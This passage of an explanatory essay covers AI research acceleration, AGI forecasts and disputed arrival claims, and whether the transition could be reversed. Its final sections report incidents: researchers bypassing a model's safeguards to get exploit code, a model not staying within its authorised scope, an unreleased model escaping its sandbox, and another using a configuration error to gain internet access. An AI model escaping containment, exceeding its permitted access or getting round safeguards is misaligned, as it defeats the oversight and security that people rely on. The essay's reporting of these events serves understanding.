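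Progress would show no visible jump at the dividing line of r = 1. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the fifth takes about 41 days when r is 0.9 and about 23 days when r is 1.1. The gap becomes large only after many more doublings.

### Partial automation and bottlenecks

So far AI has done all the research. To allow for people, write R = X · S^κ, where X is the contribution of people and chips. The exponent κ is 0 if AI contributes nothing and 1 if it does everything. If X grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of software settles at

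r · g / (1 − κr),

so κr plays the part of k in the multiplier. If r is 1.25, progress becomes self-sustaining when κ reaches 0.8, before AI has taken over all the research. If r is 0.8, even full automation makes growth only five times as fast, and growth fades if X stops rising.

A fixed supply of computing power lowers r, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives labour a weight of α in research and computing power a weight of 1 − α, which changes the ratio to r = λα/β. Its median value for α is 0.5, so fixed computing power halves r. Replacing each researcher with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast would multiply labour by 900, but on the paper's median assumptions software progress would become only about 15 times as fast.

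Their formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips, though with diminishing returns. If researchers can do nothing useful without large experiments, adding more researchers soon achieves almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of the leading models. Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This helps only if small experiments are a reliable guide to large models.

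AI may also be unable to automate some research tasks. Suppose that two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to it can never make the whole more than twice as efficient. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore think it likely that AI progress will come in "growth spurts", which can satisfy the condition for acceleration for a while and then stall.

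However, better AI could earn more revenue, which would pay for more chips and data and so improve AI further. Including this loop makes acceleration easier to sustain, but Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their main calculation because building data centres is slower than changing software.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by counting how many times software doubled each time the total research effort behind it doubled. Eth and Davidson use Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields.

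| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, but its estimates range from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold. They raise their own guess to between 1 and 4, because better software gives models new abilities as well as lowering their costs. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, assuming the stock of chips is fixed.

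Davidson and Houlden made such adjustments one by one. They started with the 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it to 2.8 to count new abilities. They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after a model's main training. They then lowered it to 3 for the lack of extra chips for experiments, and to 1.7 for the lack of larger machines on which to find new methods. Finally, they assumed that good ideas will be scarcer by 2030, which lowered it to 1.2. Without the doubling for new abilities, the same steps would give about 0.6.

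They allow r to be up to three times higher or lower than 1.2 and estimate a 60% chance that progress would at first accelerate. That percentage is the share of their assumed range above 1, so it reflects their judgement and is not a separate finding. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also have doubts about the underlying data. For example, counts of research papers miss ideas that one field borrows from another or that companies take from universities. They conclude that experiments would be a better way to make progress.

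### Whether AI has reached the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They ask how much a one-point rise in the index would have to increase research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. Three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

1. The growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this is about 1.
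2. The proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, which is the unknown.
3. The number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. The relationship between ECI and training compute suggests about 6.5.

The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its actual value by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

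Multiplying the three numbers gives a k of about 0.56. At that value, AI's help would eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be with people and chips alone, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return to each point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the recent return would be about twice as high and above the threshold. The first of the three numbers, the growth of algorithmic efficiency in leading models, is also uncertain. The estimates they list range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The required return would be about 18% per point at the slowest rate and about 7%, below the 9% average, at the fastest. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the required return.

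Two of the economists wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also explained that the paper avoids "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to its own development, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or to improvement without human help. Like "AGI", the term has no agreed boundary, but the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is exact, though its value is hard to measure.

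### What AI developers report

AI developers have published many signs that AI is doing more of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

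When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up less. If writing code takes up a quarter of a project and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast. The quality of AI's research decisions is more relevant. In an Anthropic comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

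OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure research output.

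Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. In the multiplier model, a lasting doubling corresponds to k = 0.5, so this suggests that k is below 0.5, although each round of improvements takes time to affect the next. METR's estimate that Anthropic's index scores have been growing 1.9 times as fast is consistent with this, because more staff and chips can also speed up progress.

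### The sceptics' case

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect explosive growth have not justified such a strong assumption. He gave several reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and in fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him and add that growth in finite systems usually follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it becomes infinite. They do not know where the automation of AI research would level off.

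The growth model already accounts for the first of Thorstad's reasons, since β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that progress can accelerate even as improvements require more and more work, provided that the capacity to do the work grows faster still. Steady gains on a performance scale are also compatible with acceleration. If each extra ECI point raised research productivity by 20%, a steady rise in the index would make research exponentially more productive.

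Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, because estimates of r from past data cannot show which steps will hold up research once AI does the rest. METR's experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model provide some evidence. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after it had spent a few thousand dollars, while human work kept producing gains. This result comes from one run on one task. It is consistent with *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which describes a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A more capable AI might find harder improvements, but an agent that only exhausts the easy ones gives research a single boost and cannot keep it accelerating.

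Naam's points about Anthropic catching up and about OpenAI's short time horizons concern the evidence that acceleration has begun. Short horizons are evidence that models can't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about k, because a researcher can still get much more done by handing over many short tasks and checking the results.

Even supporters of the feedback argument expect the acceleration to end. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches its limits, so if r starts at 1.2, acceleration ends after a sixth of the possible doublings. They estimate a probability of about 60% that the first year after full automation will bring at least three years of progress at recent rates, and about 20% that it will bring at least ten. These estimates assume that people do not pause the work to check that it is safe.

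### How this threshold relates to AGI

None of the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration includes generality. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and their condition depends only on the narrow ones. An AI that was very good at designing training methods but poor at vision and office work could therefore meet the condition before anyone would call it an AGI. Cunningham and colleagues consider acceleration in narrow abilities alone more likely in the near term than acceleration that includes broad abilities. Such a narrow acceleration could produce breakthroughs in mathematics and software, where computers can check results easily, while messier work improved slowly.

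AGI could also come first. A system that matched the median person on most cognitive tasks would still fall far short of the specialists who design leading models, so it might add little to their research. The threshold would then come only after further improvements. If r is below 1, software improvements alone would never reach the threshold, however general the systems became. The order could also affect the outcome, because r should fall as software approaches its limits. Eth and Davidson infer that the sooner AI can take over all AI research, the more likely r is to still be above 1.

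Acceleration that begins in AI research might spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn efficiently from a few examples during use. This could give models the long-term learning they currently lack, and a system that had been improving only at AI research could then meet many definitions of AGI in quick succession.

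## Expert surveys, forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

A forecast of AGI usually gives a date and a probability, such as a 50% chance by 2040. That is a complete answer if the boundary is sharp and everyone knows where it is, but if the boundary is a fuzzy region, the forecaster has also chosen which level of ability within it counts as AGI, often without saying so.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both give AGI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2036. Ana is sure that AI will match people on 50% of cognitive tasks in 2030, 70% in 2035 and 90% in 2040, but she gives each of these levels a one-third chance of being the right threshold for AGI. Ben is sure that 70% is the right threshold but unsure whether AI will reach it by 2036. An unexpectedly weak year for AI should lower Ben's probability, while an argument about the meaning of "AGI" could change Ana's without any new evidence about the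 technology.

Asking for dates at several levels separates these two kinds of doubt. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) did this in a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50.

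Answers in this form also show how sudden a change people expect. Someone who expects a phase change in the breadth of AI should put the dates for 60%, 90% and 99% close together. These respondents spread them over four decades, and expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

A phase change would make it risky to extend past trends. Iron's magnetisation is zero above a critical temperature, so someone who extrapolated from measurements taken only there would wrongly predict that it stays zero at lower temperatures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that emergent abilities make it hard to plan ahead. Its example is adding large numbers, at which models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step. A graph of scores against model size would not have predicted this improvement, because it came from a new way of prompting.

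Someone who expects a phase change should therefore forecast when the control parameter will reach its critical value, rather than extrapolate from the scores. That requires a theory of where the critical value is, which Lavie and colleagues have for a single attention head but nobody has for generality.

### Two wordings, decades apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about when machines will outperform people at everything, each time with two versions of the question. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. The next table gives the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

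| Year of survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who gave later dates for machines being able to do every job than for machines being able to do every task. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising, because an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. The gap had already appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), whose respondents put full automation 122 years away.

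Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possible ones. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or taken full automation to mean that employers had actually replaced every worker.

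The forecasts also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Half of them named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

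Part of the 69-year gap comes from how the researchers combine the answers. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then average the curves. If half of the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2090, the average would stay at 50% for the sixty years in between, and any year in that period could equally serve as the 50% date. The real average for full automation is almost that flat. It reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, rising about half a percentage point a year, so if respondents became five points more confident, the 50% date could move a decade earlier. At the 10% level, the two wordings are only ten years apart.

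The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence also fit poorly with the forecasts for individual tasks. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were already expected within a decade, which left less room for movement. Even so, respondents seem to have revised their general impression of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do. They also expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 2050, three years after they expected machines to surpass people at every task. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 holds up, AI has helped to solve such a problem about 24 years ahead of that forecast, but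 it has not yet done many of the easier tasks that high-level machine intelligence would require.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before GPT-5. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisation wrote to 19,874 addresses, about one person in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. Despite these faults, the series is good evidence that a single survey date for "AGI" is of little use without the exact question, because in every round researchers gave dates more than fifty years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same event.

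### Metaculus and its lists of tests

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tries to avoid this problem by replacing the word with a list of tests. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI and a harder one about the first "general" AI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early copy of the easier question and lists its criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria of the harder question for a betting market on the same outcome.

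| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it |
| Language and knowledge | At least 90% on a test of what ambiguous sentences mean | At least 75% in every subject of a broad exam, and 90% on average |
| Maths or programming | Beats three quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems with its first answer |
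| Acting | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Builds a large scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot parts |
| Median date (2026) | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The two medians are more than three years apart, although many people would call either system AGI. Metaculus itself once used that term for the easier one. The early copy of the question has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title, and the word "weakly" was added later. The harder question is also partly about robotics. A system could match people on every cognitive task, and so be an AGI in the usual sense, but not qualify until years later, when robotic hands are good enough to assemble the car.

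Both questions require one unified system to pass every listed test, so the arrival date depends on the hardest one. This is the same rule as scoring a system by its weakest ability. It makes arrival later than a forecaster might guess by considering each test separately. If a system had an independent 84% chance of passing each of four tests by some date, it would have only about a 50% chance of passing all four.

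Someone also has to run the tests or credibly announce that a system could pass them. In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. Over the next year, it slipped by more than four months despite rapid progress in AI. Forecasters may have allowed for the fact that developers have little reason to enter a model for a defunct chatbot prize or test it on a game from 1984. They may also have noticed that time was passing and nobody had claimed the result.

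The lists still leave some decisions to human judgement. If people disagree about whether a system meets the criteria in the easier question, the person who wrote the question and two experts of his choosing decide by majority vote. A similar committee can decide the harder question, and Metaculus' administrators judge whether the Turing test was well designed. These rules are a sensible way to close a question, but they force a yes or no answer in borderline cases.

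Metaculus forecasters also estimate how long after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. The median is 28 months, but the middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to nearly ten years, so there is little agreement about a sudden takeoff. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from different groups of forecasters need not be consistent, and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence. Still, forecasts that place superintelligence before general AI suggest that some people rely on a question's title when they answer, while others follow its detailed criteria.

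### Forecasting without the word

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of AI experts about scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In its "rapid" scenario, AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compress years of research into days or weeks, outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, and gave 28% to a slow scenario in which AI is a useful assistant and little more. A reader replied that this summary misreports the answers, so the percentages warrant some caution.

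The scenario has the same weakness as a list of tests, because its four achievements might arrive years apart. Worse, if an AI cured cancer but wrote dull novels, the panel would argue about which scenario had come true. The panel's forecasts on other questions are much easier to check. Portfolio reports that the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. It also notes that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

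Forecasts of measurable quantities can also be checked against what happened. AI Digest collected forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenues and public concern about AI for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses them. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Forecasters can apparently predict AI capabilities fairly well a year ahead while overestimating some of their effects and underestimating others.

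In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capabilities separately from their effects. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of such jobs the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. For comparison, he says personal computers took about twenty years to spread. By his reasoning, AGI would arrive sooner if AI speeds up its own development, and later if computing power runs short or if written notes cannot make up for AI's lack of memory.

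A delay of three or ten years between AI being able to do a task and being used for it is long compared with the time at issue in most disputes about the exact date of AGI. A forecaster who thinks AGI arrived in 2026 and another who expects it in 2029 could agree completely about employment in 2035.

### Disagreement about the word and about the machines

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the contested word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree about anything. If they make the same predictions about what a system will do on every task, they disagree only about what to call it.

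By this test, the argument about AGI is only partly about the meaning of words. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. On that definition, 23 respondents (22.3%) said that AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

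The researchers gave different answers despite sharing a definition. They could have done so while agreeing on every test result, because "wide range" and "well-trained" are open to interpretation. Their answers about method are harder to explain as differences in interpretation. Some 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough and 19.4% that they were enough. Whatever they mean by AGI, people who expect current methods to stall should make different predictions about next year's models from people who don't. The poll is small and may not be representative. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight points on the 22.3%.

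Researchers may also underestimate how much they disagree with one another. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot", though their individual forecasts varied very widely.

### Four years of announcements

People have announced the arrival of AGI at different times since 2023, which suggests that it has no sharp boundary that everybody can see. In the 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of that year were already general, despite many flaws, and that later generations would recognise them as the first examples of AGI, as people now recognise the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They saw a discontinuity between narrow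 and general systems, but thought that researchers should score generality on several dimensions rather than as a yes or no. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about language models, replied with Ernest Davis that reports of the birth of AGI were greatly exaggerated.

The economist Tyler Cowen also announced, in April 2025, that OpenAI's o3 was AGI. He relied more on his own impression of its answers than on any benchmark, and added that AGI would not be much of a social event in itself because people would take a long time to learn to use it. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that existing models had human-level general intelligence by reasonable standards. They said a machine need not be perfect or good at everything, since no person is.

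GPT-6 Astra debuted in September 2026 and did very well on ARC-AGI-3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a briefing for journalists with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. A few days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

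These announcements span almost three years, during which the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 40 points. The people who made them agree that AGI exists but name different systems as the first. They differ partly because they used different standards and partly because they assessed AI at different times. Whatever separates narrow from general AI was not obvious enough for them all to notice it at the same time.

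Brockman has reached much the same conclusion about how recognisable AGI's arrival is. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he calls AGI "almost this blurry thing" and says OpenAI had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would agree on, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports him as saying that AGI came in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had predicted. Historians often date gradual changes in retrospect, and Brockman still expects people to do the same for AGI in a few years, dating it to about this time, perhaps to GPT-6 Astra.

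### The replies, and who gains

ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Marcus also disputed the claim. The Australian magazine Information Age collected other replies. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and leaves out many others. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward.

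Brockman could accept Walsh's prediction. A system might fail at some things an eight-year-old finds easy and still outperform adults at most paid work, so on this point the two may be applying different criteria to the same machine. The charter's definition is more of a problem for OpenAI, because even the later GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's trial of real tasks at Epoch AI. Those tasks are a small sample of the economy, but they are closer to what the charter describes than puzzle games are.

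Many of those who announce AGI have money at stake. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggests that it needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and makes the chips that such models run on. Forrester, a business consultancy, declared in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra had reached the first of four stages of AGI, and pointed its clients to a longer report. But Forrester published its definition 13 months before Astra appeared, so it at least did not write the definition to fit the model.

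A financial interest in a claim makes it weaker evidence, though not false. Suppose a company would announce AGI with probability 90% if its model met some definition and 60% if it didn't. Someone who had put the chance that the model met the definition at 50% should raise it only to 60% on hearing the announcement. Brockman's remark about bits and pieces deserves more weight than his claim that AGI has arrived, because a single historic moment would make better publicity. But the remark also helps OpenAI, since a company that calls the boundary blurry doesn't have to name a test its model could fail.

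Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagrees with Brockman, its president, about whether the term "AGI" matters. Information Age quotes Altman calling it an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying, shortly before Brockman's briefing, that declaring AGI would have no significance. He thought AGI was "sort of" here, or close, and said that people at OpenAI talk more about a "continuous ramp" towards superintelligence. Given this disagreement, an announcement by OpenAI cannot settle whether AGI exists.

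### "If it were AGI, nobody would dispute it"

Sceptics sometimes argue that if a machine really were an AGI, its abilities would be so plain that nobody could deny it, so a machine whose status people dispute isn't one. The conclusion follows from the premises, and people plainly do dispute it. But the premise that nobody could deny a real AGI assumes that AGI has a sharp boundary, that people can see when a system has crossed it, and that they all mean the same thing by the word.

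Each of these assumptions could be wrong. If epistemicists are right, nobody can locate the boundary, so informed people could reasonably deny that a system just past it was an AGI, even though it would be one. If AGI is instead an essentially contested concept, better machines will not end the dispute. People on either side can also have financial or reputational reasons to keep arguing. For example, a critic who has denied for years that language models could be general may lose credibility by conceding.

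The disagreement about Astra is still some evidence for a weaker claim, that Astra is not a clear case of AGI, at least on the definitions people commonly use. Informed people who share a definition should rarely disagree about a clear case, just as nobody seriously disputes that a pocket calculator is narrow. But the disagreement does not show that Astra falls short of AGI, because a borderline system would produce the same disagreement, as would one that is clearly general on one definition and clearly not on another.

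Historians still argue about which machine was the first computer, though no one doubts that computers exist. The candidates include the ENIAC, the Atanasoff-Berry machine, Britain's wartime Colossus and the Manchester prototype of 1948, and the choice depends on whether a computer must be electronic, programmable or able to store its own program. If AGI follows the same course, people may come to agree that it exists without ever agreeing on when it began.

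Walsh's wager suggests a better test than counting objections. Before the next model appears, researchers could list ordinary things that children do easily and current systems fail at, then see how long it takes for systems to do them. People who refuse to call any machine general could be wrong about the outcome, as could people who think AGI arrived in 2023.

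## Whether the transition could be reversed

Reversing the transition to AGI could mean making a general system narrow again, taking it out of use, losing the knowledge of how to build one, or ending society's reliance on it. Any one of these could happen without the others. For example, a government could ban a system while thousands of engineers still knew how to build it.

A useful question for each of the three views, whether sharp line, fuzzy region or phase change, is whether the transition would show hysteresis, meaning that reversing it would take more than restoring the earlier conditions.

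### Making a general system narrow

Cutting training compute does not reduce an existing model's abilities, because they depend on its parameters, which stay the same when training stops. To make the model narrower, a developer has to change those parameters.

Neural networks can lose old abilities when they are trained on new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, shows how it happens. Suppose the model answers one question with a + b, which should equal 2, and another with a alone, which should equal 3. If a and b both start at 1, the answer to the first question is right. Training on the second question alone raises a to 3, which changes the answer to the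 first question to 4. Setting b to −1 would make both answers right, but the second answer doesn't depend on b, so the training leaves b at 1.

Something similar can happen when developers fine-tune a language model, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts. In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models with one to seven billion parameters on a series of tasks. The models got worse at reasoning, reading comprehension and general knowledge, and the larger ones tended to decline more.

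Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found in 1989 that neural networks relearned forgotten material much faster than they had first learned it, so some of the original learning had survived. Fine-tuning normally produces a changed copy of a model, so a developer who has kept the original can restore the lost abilities by loading it.

Developers sometimes try to remove one ability from a model and leave the rest intact, which researchers call unlearning. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. This took about one hour on a single graphics chip, compared with 184,000 chip-hours for the original training, and hardly affected the model's scores on common tests. But abilities that researchers thought they had removed could often be recovered. Unlearning seems to hide an ability more than it erases it, so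 a model that has unlearned a subject differs from one that never learned it.

Generality would be harder to remove if it consisted of many separate skills. It would be easier to remove if it came from one added component, such as an external memory store, because an engineer could disconnect that component. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness, and switching it back to the standard harness would immediately undo that gain.

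### Taking a system out of use

Withdrawing a model from use leaves its abilities intact. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

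Before the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an interest in making the order look unnecessary, but if its tests were sound, the ability that had worried the government was still widely available after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

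Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce between the company and the administration. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models and computing power for testing them. Lifting the order therefore didn't restore the conditions of 9 June, which is a mild form of hysteresis in the rules around the model. Anthropic continued developing the Fable line despite the interruption and had reached Fable 5.2 by November.

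Shelving a model before its public release delayed OpenAI's next step in capability by only a short time. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying subscribers. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the new model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. It was also OpenAI's first public model with a "high" risk rating for its ability to speed up AI development, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

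OpenAI also paused training twice. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused work on its leading models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

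During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the company barred internet access when it restarted training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a separate review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

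A pause leaves existing models as capable as before. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, stopping all progress for 11 days would leave it about 0.4 points lower than otherwise, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph. The security changes could matter for much longer than the delay.

### Losing the knowledge

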